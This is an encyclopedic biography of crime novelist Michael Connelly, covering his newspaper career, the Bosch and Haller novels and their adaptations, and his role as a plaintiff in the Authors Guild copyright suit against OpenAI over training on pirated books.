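# Michael Connelly: crime reporter, novelist and plaintiff against OpenAI

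## From the University of Florida to the crime beat in Los Angeles

Michael Connelly (born 1956) is an American crime novelist and former newspaper crime reporter. He created the Los Angeles police detective Harry Bosch and the lawyer Mickey Haller. Since September 2023 he has been a named plaintiff, with the Authors Guild (the largest US professional organization of published writers), in a copyright suit against OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The suit concerns the copying of books to train large language models, programs that produce text by predicting the next word. His 2025 novel *The Proving Ground* depicts an AI company on trial. In The Strand Magazine's *Interview with Michael Connelly*, he said he had not looked into ChatGPT, partly because he did not want to be "using AI while I'm suing AI".

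### Construction, Chandler and journalism school

Connelly's family moved from Philadelphia to Florida when he was 12, according to *Michael Connelly's Biography* on his website. His father developed property, and Connelly entered the University of Florida in Gainesville to study construction, which he called "the family line" to CrimeReads, an online magazine about crime writing. He struggled with the courses and took eighteen months off, working menial jobs.

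Connelly's plans changed when he saw *The Long Goodbye* on dollar movie night at the student union. The film was Robert Altman's 1973 version of a novel by Raymond Chandler, who wrote detective stories set in the Los Angeles of the 1940s and 1950s. Connelly bought the book and then read the rest of Chandler's work. In *Inside the Criminal Mind of Michael Connelly*, a 2022 interview for AARP, the American organization for older people, he placed this in 1975, his freshman year. The CrimeReads profile places it close to his break from college and gives his age when he decided to write as 21, which would make it 1977 or 1978. The discrepancy is minor, but nearly all the information about these years comes from Connelly's own accounts decades later.

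He was already somewhat curious about detectives. At 16, driving home from his job as a hotel dishwasher, he saw a running man throw something into a hedge, where he found a gun wrapped in a towel. He followed the man to a bar, then went home to tell his father, but the man had gone by the time they led the police there. Detectives questioned him repeatedly that night, and the encyclopedia entry *Connelly, Michael* quotes him as saying they seemed "very hardened individuals".

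Connelly and his father discussed the long odds of making a living from novels. Connelly told CrimeReads that they worked out together that he needed to be a lawyer, a cop or a reporter to get into the world of crime. In the AARP interview, the idea came from his father, who suggested that he go into journalism, get on the police beat and "learn the world you want to write about", so that he would have an interesting job if the novels failed. Connelly changed his major to journalism and minored in creative writing, where the novelist Harry Crews was one of his teachers. UF College of Journalism and Communications (2015) lists him as a 1980 graduate.

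### Police reporting in Florida

Connelly's first job, in 1980, was as a police reporter for the Daytona Beach News-Journal. In 1981 he moved to a larger paper, the Fort Lauderdale News and Sun-Sentinel, where he stayed six years. He worked there during the so-called cocaine wars, when murder and other violence surged in South Florida.

Connelly chose to stay on the police beat, which most young reporters try to leave, because he hoped to learn about the world he wanted to write about, he told January Magazine in 1999. A police reporter visits stations, phones detectives, reads court files and goes to crime scenes. Most killings get a few paragraphs, and a few make the front page. By his own account, he learned a work ethic from having to write every day, and he saw how police officers live. He told AARP that he was there to make sure everybody knew when the police did wrong, but that he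 also met officers he thought "pretty heroic" and tries to put aspects of them into his characters.

### The article on Flight 191

A story about an air crash took Connelly out of Florida. On August 2, 1985, Delta Flight 191 from Fort Lauderdale crashed in a thunderstorm on its approach to Dallas-Fort Worth. The Dallas Morning News covered it as breaking news and became a finalist for a 1986 Pulitzer Prize. The Pulitzer Prizes commend the paper's work "under deadline pressure" on their *Finalist* page.

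According to Connelly's website, he and two colleagues spent several months of 1986 interviewing survivors of the plane crash for a magazine story. The archive of IRE, an association of investigative reporters, dates the article to July 27, 1986, a few days before the anniversary of the crash, and describes it as a reconstruction of the flight's final minutes. Connelly interviewed Gilbert Greene, a Florida State University student who had come out of the wreck without a visible scar but, like many of the others, felt guilty for having survived. "Nobody walks away," Greene told him. According to the CrimeReads account, no other story Connelly wrote as a journalist affected him so much.

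The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* listing for feature writing in 1987 names "Michael Connelly, Robert McClure and Malinda Reink" (so spelled) for "Into the Storm--the Story of Flight 191", which it calls "a sensitive reconstruction of an airplane crash". The prize went to Steve Twomey for a profile of life aboard an aircraft carrier. Later accounts of Connelly's honor are imprecise. His website says the story was "short-listed", the encyclopedia entry dates a nomination to 1986, and January Magazine gives the wrong flight number and places the newspaper in Orlando.

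The Los Angeles Times then offered Connelly a job. According to his website and CrimeReads, the offer was a direct result of the article. The dates fit, but Connelly is the only source for the connection.

### A week with the homicide squad

Connelly's best-documented Florida story, "The Call", ran in the Sun-Sentinel on October 25, 1987, during his last year in Florida. It is the first story in *Crime Beat* (2006), a collection of his newspaper work. It follows the Fort Lauderdale homicide squad through one week, beginning on Monday, June 29, when two officers and a locksmith find an apartment manager named Walter Moody stabbed in the back. Moody is the city's 38th homicide victim of the year, compared with 42 in all of 1986.

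Connelly tells it in the present tense and mostly from the perspective of the squad's sergeant, George Hurt, who has gone home early with bad sinuses when the telephone rings. That night somebody shoots a man walking to a pub. On Thursday a third man dies in hospital of gunshot wounds. The detectives spend the days in between following false leads and knocking on doors, the "almost always boring legwork" that television leaves out. A local TV station shows a sketch of the suspect in one killing and wrongly links it to another. By the end of Friday the detectives have cleared two of the three cases, one because the suspect offered to come in and talk, while the third remains open.

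The article is full of details that someone had to be there to see. When the police leave Moody's building, there are five empty coffee cups on the walkway and 36 cigarette butts on the ground. Hurt sits at his desk with an earpiece of his reading glasses between his teeth, and the plastic tip has a groove from all the times he has done this before. One of the three men in suits who carry the bodies out has blue tears tattooed at the corners of his eyes. A Washington Post review, which Barnes & Noble quotes on its page for the collection, mentions the earpiece and the tears and says that both reappear in the Bosch novels.

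The article is also a check on Connelly's memory. He told CrimeReads about working cases with a squad of six detectives, "one of the luckiest breaks I ever had", and about sitting across from a woman detective while she telephoned her daughter because a case was keeping her at work. These details closely match "The Call", in which Hurt's squad has six detectives and one of them, Vicki Russo, rings her daughter to say she will be late. The order of events seems to be different. In his CrimeReads account, the squad came before the crash article, but the week in "The Call" came eleven months after it, unless Connelly had spent time with the same detectives earlier.

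Connelly used other cases more directly in his fiction. The *Crime Beat* page on his website traces *Trunk Music*, a 1997 Bosch novel, to the unsolved killing of a man found in the trunk of his Rolls-Royce.

### The Los Angeles Times

Connelly moved to Los Angeles in 1987 without ever having visited the city. He recalled in a radio piece carried by WGLT (2007), an Illinois public station, that an editor there told him he was now in "a sunny place for shady people". He worked from a suburban bureau, and another editor told him his writing would never get him to the main newsroom downtown. He told CrimeReads that he "talked to about 100 detectives a week" in his first year, when he was trying to get inside the police stations.

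*Truth Far Stranger Than Fiction in the O.J. Saga*, a first-person commentary in the Los Angeles Times from June 1994, describes a crime reporter's work at the paper. The archived text has no byline, but the writer is almost certainly Connelly, because he came from Florida, covered crime for the Times for six years and left to write mystery novels. He describes talking on the phone with a detective about a killing in North Hollywood and putting him on hold to take a call from the accused man, who wanted to give his side. The man kept calling collect from jail until Connelly stopped accepting the charges.

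*Most of Warner's Missing Animation Cels Are Recovered* (Connelly, 1991) is an example of Connelly's routine reporting. The Times printed it on December 27, less than a month before his first novel came out. Someone had taken more than 3,000 hand-painted cartoon drawings from a Warner Bros. studio, and the company hired private investigators and sued for copyright infringement without involving the police. Connelly based the story on federal court records, including an investigator's affidavit about buying ten drawings for $1,000 at a restaurant. He also quoted the studio's attorney, reached a young artist who said he had rescued the drawings from the trash, and noted that he could not reach the artist's girlfriend.

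The method depended on people talking, and sometimes they refused. In June 1990 teenagers found the body of Ronald Baker in a railroad tunnel above Chatsworth Park, with occult graffiti on the walls. Connelly thought he had his big Los Angeles murder. In his foreword to Jackson and McGough's book on the case, *Black Tunnel White Magic*, he writes that the police were "impenetrable" and the story "died for lack of oxygen". He learned only after leaving journalism how long the detectives had kept investigating. One of them, the co-author Rick Jackson, is among the real officers who inspired Bosch.

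### The Black Echo

All this time he was writing fiction at night. In Florida he had attempted two private-eye novels, drawing on the young runaways he had worked with at beachfront hotels as a teenager. January Magazine says he abandoned both half-finished, while CrimeReads and Publishers Weekly (2008) say he wrote them and then put them away. No publisher saw them. He came to think he had put plot first when he should have known that "character is king".

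The third attempt began with a real burglary. The Los Angeles Times' *Boring thieves had tunnel visions* recounts that a crew dug a 100-foot tunnel from a storm drain to a bank vault on Sunset Boulevard in June 1986 and took about $172,000 in cash. A year later, burglars tunneled into a Bank of America vault and took about $98,000, leaving all-terrain vehicles behind. Investigators were certain the same gang was responsible for both burglaries. They never caught anyone, and the statute of limitations ran out in 1992, the year Connelly's novel came out.

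In PBS SoCal's *True Crime Fact or Fiction*, Connelly says the heist happened on the day he arrived. *The Bank Job that Sparked The Bosch Series*, a fan's blog post, reports that at his job interview in August 1987 an editor handed him that day's paper and gave him fifteen minutes to plan a follow-up to the main story, the tunnel heist. The two accounts agree if the interview was on his first day in the city, but the blog is weak evidence. Connelly has told both PBS SoCal and CrimeReads that he sat in on a detectives' briefing about the burglary, where he got his details.

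In the novel, Bosch recognizes a dead man in a drainpipe as a fellow "tunnel rat", one of the soldiers who searched Viet Cong tunnels in Vietnam. The death leads him to a bank vault that thieves reached from the storm drains. One tip police had received about the real gang was that its members were Vietnam veterans who knew such tunnels, which may be where that part of the plot started. Connelly remembers a reviewer who found the tunneling too far-fetched, though he says it was the only part of the book based on fact. He presumably means the only part of the plot, since he also says he based Bosch partly on detectives he had met.

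Connelly wrote four evenings a week for two years. The account of the book's sale comes from him and his agent, Philip Spitzer, who both spoke to CrimeReads. In 1990 Connelly listed ten agents whose authors he admired, getting their names by phoning publishers, and mailed each of them the manuscript. Four turned it down. After eight months Spitzer, who represented the crime writer James Lee Burke, left a message on Connelly's answering machine. Connelly stood listening to it, waited fifteen minutes so as not to seem rude, and called back. Within three months Burke's editor at Little, Brown wanted the book. Spitzer offered to try for a bidding war, but Connelly said no.

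Kirkus Reviews gives the publication date of Connelly's first novel, *The Black Echo*, as January 21, 1992, and wrote that the story "sparks and smolders but never quite catches fire". Publishers Weekly was warmer, calling the book "eminently authentic". Little, Brown printed 15,000 copies and sold 12,000. The novel won the Mystery Writers of America's Edgar Award for best first novel. Connelly's website dates the award to 1992, but DeJean (2019), in *Michael Connelly's Edgar Award*, places it at the 1993 banquet, and the encyclopedia entry also gives 1993.

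He kept his newspaper job for a while after that, but the sources disagree about how long. According to CrimeReads, he left only after his fourth novel, *The Last Coyote*, was published in 1995. In January Magazine, he says he quit after *The Concrete Blonde*, his third, having taken a leave of absence to write some of it. The encyclopedia entry's career summary lists him at the Times from 1987 to 1993. His June 1994 commentary in the Times should settle the date as 1993: "Last year I gave up true crime so I could make the stuff up." This is the earliest statement, made within about a year of his departure. It also fits the January Magazine account if he meant that he quit after writing the third novel, which came out in 1994.

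## The Bosch and Haller novels, their screen versions and his standing among writers

Connelly has published 43 novels, most of them set in Los Angeles, which he once covered as a reporter. In a 2025 CrimeReads interview, he said that "there's no such thing as writer's block in a newsroom" and that newspaper deadlines had trained him to write at least a book a year, as he had done for almost 35 years.

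### Bosch and the passing of time

Bosch ages at about the same rate as his readers because Connelly sets each novel close to the year it comes out. Many other fictional detectives stay the same age for decades. Bosch was 11 when someone murdered his mother in 1961, and about 40 in *The Black Echo*. He is now in his 70s and has had a knee replacement. Injuries from one book also affect him in later ones. Radiation from a case in *The Overlook* (2007) gives him leukemia in *The Night Fire* (2019), and he is still being treated for it in *The Waiting* (2024).

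The 1992 Los Angeles riots and the September 11 attacks come up in the novels. In *Michael Connelly*, a 2026 interview on the podcast How I Write, Connelly said he uses real events because his protagonists are invented. He tries to plant their feet "in as real a world as possible", with the right streets, weather, history and police procedure. He begins every book aiming to end up in a neighborhood he has not written about before.

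Connelly uses little description. His standard example of what he calls a "telling detail" is still the groove in the Fort Lauderdale sergeant's glasses, and he thinks that more than one or two such details slow a story down. He estimates that all his physical descriptions of Bosch, over more than 20 books, would fill fewer than five pages. Bosch doesn't talk much either. He nods so often that an editor used to keep count in the margin.

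Connelly named the detective Pierce in the first draft of *The Black Echo*, after an essay in which Chandler wrote that a detective has to pierce all levels of society. He then remembered a college humanities class that had spent a month on Hieronymus Bosch, the Dutch painter of *The Garden of Earthly Delights*. He saw modern Los Angeles as a version of that garden, a metaphor he admits is strained, and he expected the name Bosch to intrigue readers who had never heard of the painter. He later gave the name Henry Pierce to the hero of *Chasing the Dime* (2002), a chemist.

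Connelly doesn't outline his novels or keep notes on his characters. He has had only two copy editors, who have kept a "bible" of facts about the characters and catch it when a new book contradicts something he wrote ten books earlier.

### *The Concrete Blonde*

The third Bosch novel, *The Concrete Blonde* (1994), shows how Connelly builds on earlier books. Before the series begins, Bosch has shot dead an unarmed man he believed to be a serial killer known as the Dollmaker, and the police department has moved him from its elite homicide squad to the Hollywood station. In this novel the man's widow sues Bosch over the shooting. During the trial the police find another woman's body with all the marks of a Dollmaker killing. She died after the suspect did, so either Bosch shot the wrong man or somebody has been copying the murders.

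The copycat is Joel Bremmer, a crime reporter at the Los Angeles Times who has written a book about the Dollmaker and uses what he knows to disguise his own killings. Connelly had also been a crime reporter at the Times until about a year before the novel came out.

Bosch spends much of the book as a defendant, listening to a lawyer argue that he is a killer. This is close to the subject Connelly says he cares about most. He told How I Write that he leaves the psychology of murderers to other writers and prefers to explore what the work does to the person who hunts them, since some of the darkness "is going to get into you."

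### *The Lincoln Lawyer*

Connelly had wanted to write about the courts for years, but he hesitated because the best-known legal thriller writers had practiced law and he had not. At the Los Angeles Dodgers' opening day in 2000 or 2001, he happened to sit next to David Ogden, an attorney who said he worked in the back of his car while a client drove. Connelly must have looked doubtful, because Ogden explained that he was not a bad lawyer. Los Angeles County had about four hundred miles of freeway and forty courthouses, and with a car for an office he could take a case in any of them. Ogden did well enough to live in Malibu, where the actor Matthew McConaughey was a neighbor.

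Ogden retired to Montana soon afterwards and had no part in writing the books. Connelly consulted his old roommate from Daytona Beach about the legal work. The roommate, once a fellow reporter, had become a federal defense attorney and drove between courthouses from Jacksonville to Fort Myers. Connelly followed him and his law partner around when he could, and paid them for their time. The novel took about five years from idea to publication, and Connelly has been asking the two men questions for 25 years.

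The result was Mickey Haller, who works from a Lincoln Town Car and lets clients who can't pay their fees drive him instead. Asya Muchnick, Connelly's editor, told Publishers Weekly in 2025 that he first described the premise to her by saying that, for a defense lawyer, "there is no client as scary as an innocent ..." In the novel, Haller takes on a rich man accused of assault and comes to suspect him of a murder for which an earlier client is in prison. Haller had talked that client into pleading guilty.

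Little, Brown was nervous about *The Lincoln Lawyer*. Readers want Bosch to succeed from the first page because he is looking for a murderer, whereas Haller usually starts out defending someone who may well be guilty. Connelly also sells well in countries whose courts work differently, where readers might have found an American trial confusing. He told the publisher that he had almost finished another Bosch novel, which it could rush out within four or five months if *The Lincoln Lawyer* failed. *The Lincoln Lawyer* came out in October 2005 and did well, and the next Bosch novel was not published until 2006.

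### Characters who cross over

Bosch and Haller first meet in *The Brass Verdict* (2008), where Haller works out that they are half-brothers, sons of the same defense attorney. Bosch has known since he came back from Vietnam. The relationship lets Connelly put a policeman and a defense lawyer on the same case. In *The Crossing* (2015), Bosch, by then out of the department, investigates for Haller and helps clear an innocent man, though he dislikes working for the defense.

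Renée Ballard, a detective on the night shift in Hollywood, first appeared in *The Late Show* (2017). She and Bosch share five later novels, from *Dark Sacred Night* (2018) to *The Waiting*. Jack McEvoy, a journalist, is another recurring character. Connelly's newest lead is Stilwell, a sheriff's detective on Catalina Island, off the Los Angeles coast. Mattix (2026), in *Small Island, Big Crime*, notes that Stilwell was introduced in 2025 without a first name. The second Stilwell book, *Ironwood*, came out on May 19, 2026, according to The Unseen Library's five-star review, *Ironwood by Michael Connelly* (2026), and a third is due in 2027.

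Bosch, Haller and Ballard all appear in Connelly's latest novel, *The Hollow*, which his website lists for release on October 27, 2026 in the United States and November 5 in Britain and Ireland. As a boy, Bosch lived in the MacLaren Children's Center, a real and notorious home for wards of the state. Haller tells him he is entitled to $400,000 from a real multibillion-dollar settlement with former residents. Bosch would rather find out who killed a boy called Chops, whose body was found in a space under the stairs.

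Connelly was on page 30 of this novel when he gave the How I Write interview, apparently in February 2026, since he mentions having watched the Olympics the night before. He had started the book two weeks earlier. He was opening with a small separate case, based on a true story a detective had told him. He thought the main case was a gamble because after 60 years the killer was probably dead, so there would be no villain to corner and no gun battle.

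The finished book turned out differently. Bookreporter's review of *The Hollow* describes the small case, in which Bosch hides a microphone in flowers at a murdered woman's grave and her husband takes them home. But the trail from MacLaren then leads to a living gangster, an FBI sting and a missile sale to the Russians. The gangster also took part in the Wonderland murders, a real unsolved case from 1981 that Connelly had covered in a podcast and a documentary series. The change of plan is good evidence that he writes without an outline.

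Bookreporter calls the novel the 21st in the Bosch series, while other lists count it as the 26th. The difference is the five books that Bosch shares with Ballard.

### Two films he had little to do with

Clint Eastwood directed and starred in *Blood Work* (2002), based on Connelly's 1998 novel about a retired FBI agent who searches for the murderer of the woman whose heart he received. Matthew McConaughey played Haller in *The Lincoln Lawyer* (2011). Connelly told AARP in 2022 that he had "really nothing to do with the two films" and that film studios "kind of tap you on the head" and send you away.

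Connelly told Hicks that he made one contribution to the second film. McConaughey phoned and asked to meet the lawyer who had advised Connelly on the book, and Connelly introduced him to an old roommate. Ogden did not meet his famous neighbor until the premiere, where Connelly made him arrive in a Lincoln.

McConaughey liked the part and talked on set about playing Haller again in a series. He then moved on to more serious roles, won an Oscar and never returned to Haller. Connelly told him he would take the character to television unless McConaughey wanted another film, and McConaughey answered, "go with God".

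### Television and the producer's job

Before *Bosch*, Connelly had co-created *Level 9*, an action television series that ran for 13 episodes in 2000 and 2001. Amazon released a pilot of *Bosch* in 2014, with Titus Welliver in the lead. The series ran for seven seasons, until 2021, and its sequel *Bosch: Legacy* ran for three more, until 2025. The two shows total 98 episodes, and Connelly was attracted by having that much room for a character. He also had doubts, because he had let readers imagine Bosch for themselves for two decades and was now showing them what Bosch looked like. "I kind of betrayed them," he told How I Write. Some readers tell him they won't watch the shows for that reason.

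He offered *The Lincoln Lawyer* to Amazon first, pointing out its connection to Bosch. According to Connelly, the people in charge saw no value in a second Connelly show because they thought they already had his audience. CBS developed the series and dropped it, and Netflix picked it up and launched it in 2022. In the novels Haller has a Mexican mother, which the film had ignored, and Netflix told Connelly early on that it would cast a Mexican American actor. The part went to Manuel Garcia-Rulfo. Bosch and Haller can't meet on screen because the brothers are on rival platforms. Connelly has told both AARP and Hicks that getting Amazon and Netflix to cooperate would be on a par with world peace.

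His descriptions of his role vary. In 2022 he told AARP that he worked in the writers' rooms of both shows and did not get involved in casting. Three years later he told Hicks that executive producer is "mostly a vanity credit" and that the decision he most wants to be in the room for is the casting of the lead. The two statements about casting are hard to reconcile, though he may have been thinking of the supporting parts in 2022.

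The rest of his account is more consistent. He is most active in a show's first season, when the characters move from page to screen, and steps back once he trusts the people in charge. He reads the scripts and has written some of them. He also helps choose the showrunner, the head writer who has the final word on each episode, and looks for someone who wants to capture the book rather than improve on it. He estimates that in 148 episodes he has objected fewer than ten times that a character wouldn't say or do something.

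Connelly has no contractual right to approve the lead actor, but journalists ask him for interviews whenever a show comes out. He told Hicks that the studios would not want him telling interviewers "they cast the wrong guy", and he called this an unspoken threat.

Several of the series have new seasons on the way:

- *The Lincoln Lawyer*: The fourth season began streaming on February 5, 2026, according to Netflix Tudum's *The Lincoln Lawyer Season 4 Has Cruised onto Screens* (2026), on the company's own news site. A fifth and last season will have ten episodes, which draw on the novel *Resurrection Walk*. Connelly expects it in 2027, as Deshler (2026), in *The Lincoln Lawyer Season 5*, reports. There is also talk of a spin-off, which Utley (2026), in *The Lincoln Lawyer Is Ending, But It's Getting A Spinoff*, describes as only a reported plan.
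- *Ballard*: Maggie Q has played the detective on Amazon's Prime Video since 2025. All eight episodes of the second season arrive on February 24, 2027, with Welliver again appearing as Bosch, according to Hense (2026), in *Prime Video Unveils Premiere Date for Season 2 of "Ballard"*.
- *Bosch: Start of Watch*: This prequel starts on January 10, 2027. In its press release, MGM+ (2026) describes Bosch as a 26-year-old rookie in the Los Angeles of 1992.

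The prequel contradicts the novels, in which Bosch joined the police in the 1970s and was a veteran detective by 1992. Connelly told Hicks that he would not write prequel novels to go with it because they would conflict with the existing books. He was excited about the show because its writers had no novel to adapt, and he went to the writers' room three times in the first week.

### Sales and prizes

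Published totals for Connelly's sales range from 74 million copies to about 100 million. AARP gave more than 80 million for 37 novels in May 2022. A biography from Hachette Book Group, the parent company of Little, Brown, gave 89 million by late 2025, and Michael Connelly's website gave more than 90 million, in 45 foreign languages, in early 2026. These three figures fit a steady rise of about 2.5 million copies a year. The 74 million figure, which still circulates online beside an up-to-date count of his novels, is probably old. The figure of about 100 million comes from the host of How I Write in 2026 and looks like generous rounding, because Connelly would not reach it until around 2030 at that pace. None of the totals comes with an explanation of how the copies were counted, and the most precise ones come from the author and his publisher.

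Connelly's *The Black Box* won the RBA Prize for Crime Writing in 2012, a Spanish award worth €125,000 and then the richest in the genre. His later honors were for his career as a whole. The Crime Writers' Association in Britain gave him its Diamond Dagger in 2018, and the Theakston's Old Peculier festival in Harrogate honored his outstanding contribution to crime writing in 2022. The Mystery Writers of America, where he had been president from 2003 to 2004, named him a Grand Master in 2023.

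A very large public buys Connelly's books, and his career awards show that other crime writers respect him. He has sold millions of legal thrillers but is not a lawyer, and neither his sales nor his awards give him special authority on AI.

Connelly pledged $1 million to fight book bans in Florida, together with PEN America, an organization that defends writers' freedom of expression.

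## The court record of his suit against OpenAI and Microsoft

By Connelly's account, the Authors Guild told him that OpenAI had used his books to train its chatbot and invited him to join the lawsuit as a plaintiff. He remembers ten writers taking part, but the Authors Guild's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), dated September 19, names seventeen, among them John Grisham, George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, as well as the Guild itself. In this class action, the plaintiffs sued on behalf of a larger group of professional fiction writers with the same complaint. They asked for damages for lost license fees and sales, and for a permanent injunction.

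The large language models (LLMs) behind ChatGPT contain billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine their predictions. Training adjusts these numbers. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) illustrates training with the words "drink red wine with". The model gives each possible next word a probability, perhaps 35% for "chicken" and 20% for "beef". The training program compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next, changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with millions of other excerpts. OpenAI has to copy the text before training on it, and copyright law restricts copying. The company's defense is fair use, the US rule that some copying without permission is lawful.

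### Ten paragraphs about Connelly

Paragraphs 163 to 172 of the complaint are about Connelly. According to the Authors Guild, he owns the copyrights in 46 works of fiction, "all or many of which" OpenAI copied. He had published fewer than 40 novels by then, so the list presumably includes short stories.

The plaintiffs' evidence comes from prompting ChatGPT, which accurately summarized *The Black Echo*, *The Poet*, *The Crossing* and the final chapter of *The Late Show*. It also outlined a sequel to *The Lincoln Lawyer* called "The City's Shadows", using Connelly's characters, and a sequel to *The Brass Verdict* called "Double-Edged Justice". The real sequel to *The Lincoln Lawyer* is *The Brass Verdict*. The plaintiffs conclude that ChatGPT "could not have generated" this material if OpenAI had not trained its models on his books. They wrote the same sentence about David Baldacci, Mary Bly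 and Sylvia Day.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because Connelly's novels have been popular for decades and the web is full of reviews and plot summaries of them. OpenAI uses Tolkien as an example, arguing that a model that has processed thousands of reviews and blog posts may connect the name Frodo Baggins with a hobbit and a magic ring. An outline for an invented sequel is even weaker evidence, because writing one takes little more than the characters' names and some knowledge of the genre. The final chapter of *The Late Show* is the best of the examples, since reviewers try not to give away endings, but online plot summaries often include them.

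The plaintiffs anticipated this objection. In paragraph 91, they claim that ChatGPT's summaries usually contain details missing from reviews and other public material. That would be good evidence, but the paragraphs on Connelly don't include any such details or reproduce any of the outputs. The plaintiffs also quote a January 2023 statement from ChatGPT that some of its training books were probably unauthorized, and they treat it as an admission. This is very weak evidence, because a chatbot can produce a plausible sentence about its training data without having any record of that data to check.

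In paragraph 132, the plaintiffs acknowledge that the contents of the datasets were "peculiarly within" OpenAI's knowledge, and that they were relying on its known practices, the contents of pirate libraries and their own tests.

### The downloads from LibGen

OpenAI had disclosed that it trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, partly on two collections of books called Books1 and Books2, but it would not discuss where Books2 came from. The complaint cites researchers who suspected it came from Library Genesis, or LibGen, one of the largest pirate libraries, which are websites that offer copies of books without permission.

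The plaintiffs were right that OpenAI had used LibGen. In its September 2026 brief, OpenAI acknowledges using compilations of books from the site to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee downloaded books from LibGen in October and November 2018, and how two others later downloaded more. Inside the company the collections were called "Libgen1" and "Libgen2", but OpenAI renamed them Books1 and Books2 in its published paper on GPT-3. It deleted the files in the summer of 2022 because of legal concerns. According to the plaintiffs, it has never deleted any other training collection. The public version of their brief redacts the exact number of books, but a heading puts the downloads in the millions.

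In the complaint, the plaintiffs also guessed that OpenAI could only have found enough books for GPT-4 in pirate libraries, but OpenAI says that none of the later models in the case used anything it had downloaded from LibGen. OpenAI did use Common Crawl, an archive of billions of web pages, and other public websites, and it concedes that some or all of the plaintiffs' books, or portions of them, exist on those sites.

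Neither side's main September brief mentions Connelly in its public version. The testimony they cite comes from better-known names in the case, such as Grisham, Martin and Jonathan Franzen. The authors ask for a ruling on 194 works, while OpenAI counts 212. For its motion only, OpenAI does not dispute that it trained on "one or more" of them. Novels as widely read as Connelly's were very likely in a collection of this size, but the public briefs don't identify any Connelly title in the training data.

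### From the complaint to the final briefs

The plaintiffs added Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, as a defendant in December 2023. In April 2025 their case joined about a dozen similar ones, including a suit by The New York Times, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

Authors Guild (2026) lists thirteen authors as plaintiffs alongside the Guild. Connelly is one of seven who remain from the original seventeen; the others are Baldacci, Day, Franzen, Grisham, Martin and Picoult. The newer plaintiffs include the historian Taylor Branch and the biographer Stacy Schiff, so the case no longer concerns only fiction.

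On October 27, 2025, Stein made his most important ruling so far for the book authors, refusing to dismiss their claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe copyright, as Smith reports in *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim*. OpenAI had objected that the complaint did not include the outputs. It also compared them to summaries of news articles that Stein had already found too different from the originals to infringe, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). It argued, for example, that revealing that the butler did it in an old mystery novel does not infringe the novel's copyright. Stein looked at a ChatGPT summary of Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and let the claim go ahead. He did not find that OpenAI had infringed, because at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, and he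 left fair use for later.

On September 4, 2026, both sides moved for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge can grant when there is no real dispute over facts that matter. Judge Stein had already moved the deadline for reply briefs from October 16 to November 6 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit*, 2026). On November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals. By November 24 the written arguments were complete, and the Authors Guild told members in *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) that the court would schedule a hearing. Stein had not yet ruled on fair use. If he finds a real dispute over facts that matter, the case will go to trial.

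### Purpose, nature and amount

The Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to weigh together: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. OpenAI has the burden of proof.

When courts weigh the purpose of copying, they favor uses that are "transformative", meaning that they do something new instead of replacing the original. OpenAI argues that people read novels for the story, whereas it wanted the statistical patterns of language. Its best precedent is the 2015 Google Books decision, in which the appeals court that reviews Stein's rulings allowed Google to scan millions of books to build a search tool that shows short snippets.

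The Authors Guild answers that Google built an index, while OpenAI built a machine that writes and can compete with writers. It cites Tarun Gogineni, who led OpenAI's work on writing quality and tweeted that his "research mission" was for GPT models to write the last two books of Martin's series, though one employee's tweets are weak evidence of a company's purpose. The plaintiffs also quote internal documents, but most of these quotations are blacked out in the public brief. In *Unsealed Briefs in Authors’ Case v. Microsoft/OpenAI* (2026), a press release about a later, less redacted version, the Guild claims that top executives knew the piracy was illegal. No court has adopted the plaintiffs' reading of the documents.

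Another of the authors' arguments about purpose doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They contend that OpenAI didn't need their books, because the defendants acknowledge that they could have built a working LLM without them. They cite Stein's own 2001 decision on the BBC's use of a song in a broadcast, in which he wrote that the BBC could not win on this factor if "equally informative non-infringing alternatives" existed. OpenAI responds that a model needs an enormous volume of text, which makes using whole books reasonable.

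The two sides also disagree about whether downloading the books counts as a separate use. If it does, OpenAI took for free what it could have bought, and courts have rarely excused that. If the downloads were a step in training, the new purpose may justify them, as it justified Google's scanning. Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) calls how a defendant got its copy "incidental". This looks like the weakest part of the defense. Google got its books from libraries, as OpenAI points out in its own brief, so the comparison doesn't do much to justify copies from a pirate site.

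The nature of the work favors Connelly and the other novelists because fiction is close to the core of what copyright protects. OpenAI replies that it sought the unprotected patterns in the books, and that this factor rarely decides a case. On the amount copied, the novelists point out that OpenAI copied entire books. OpenAI says what matters is how much of them reaches the public.

### Fourteen matches in 20 million conversations

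OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for text from the plaintiffs' books and found 14 exact or nearly exact passages, a rate of 0.00007%. All but two were 32 words or shorter, and the longest was 122 words. OpenAI also states that no passage exceeded 0.017% of a book. For that to be true of the 122-word passage, the book would have to be more than 700,000 words long, over twice the length of *A Game of Thrones*, so one of the figures may be wrong. The plaintiffs' own search of a larger, overlapping sample found 31 matches in 108 million conversations, which is a lower rate.

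The authors' expert also ran a very different test, sending OpenAI's models more than 5.3 million prompts. Nearly all contained a passage from one of the books and an instruction to continue it word for word. He got matching text in 0.53% of attempts, or about 28,000 times. The longest unbroken passage was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, about 0.6% of the novel. Only three passages exceeded 300 words, all from Martin's work.

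The conversation logs show how often ordinary users receive passages from the books, and most users presumably weren't asking for any. They also reflect how well OpenAI's safeguards work, because the company trains its models to refuse such requests and filters their output. The expert used OpenAI's interface for software developers instead of ChatGPT, and measured how much text the models could reproduce when deliberately prompted for it. Both results can be accurate, but neither shows whether OpenAI trained on a given book, since a model can be trained on a novel and still be unable to reproduce any of it.

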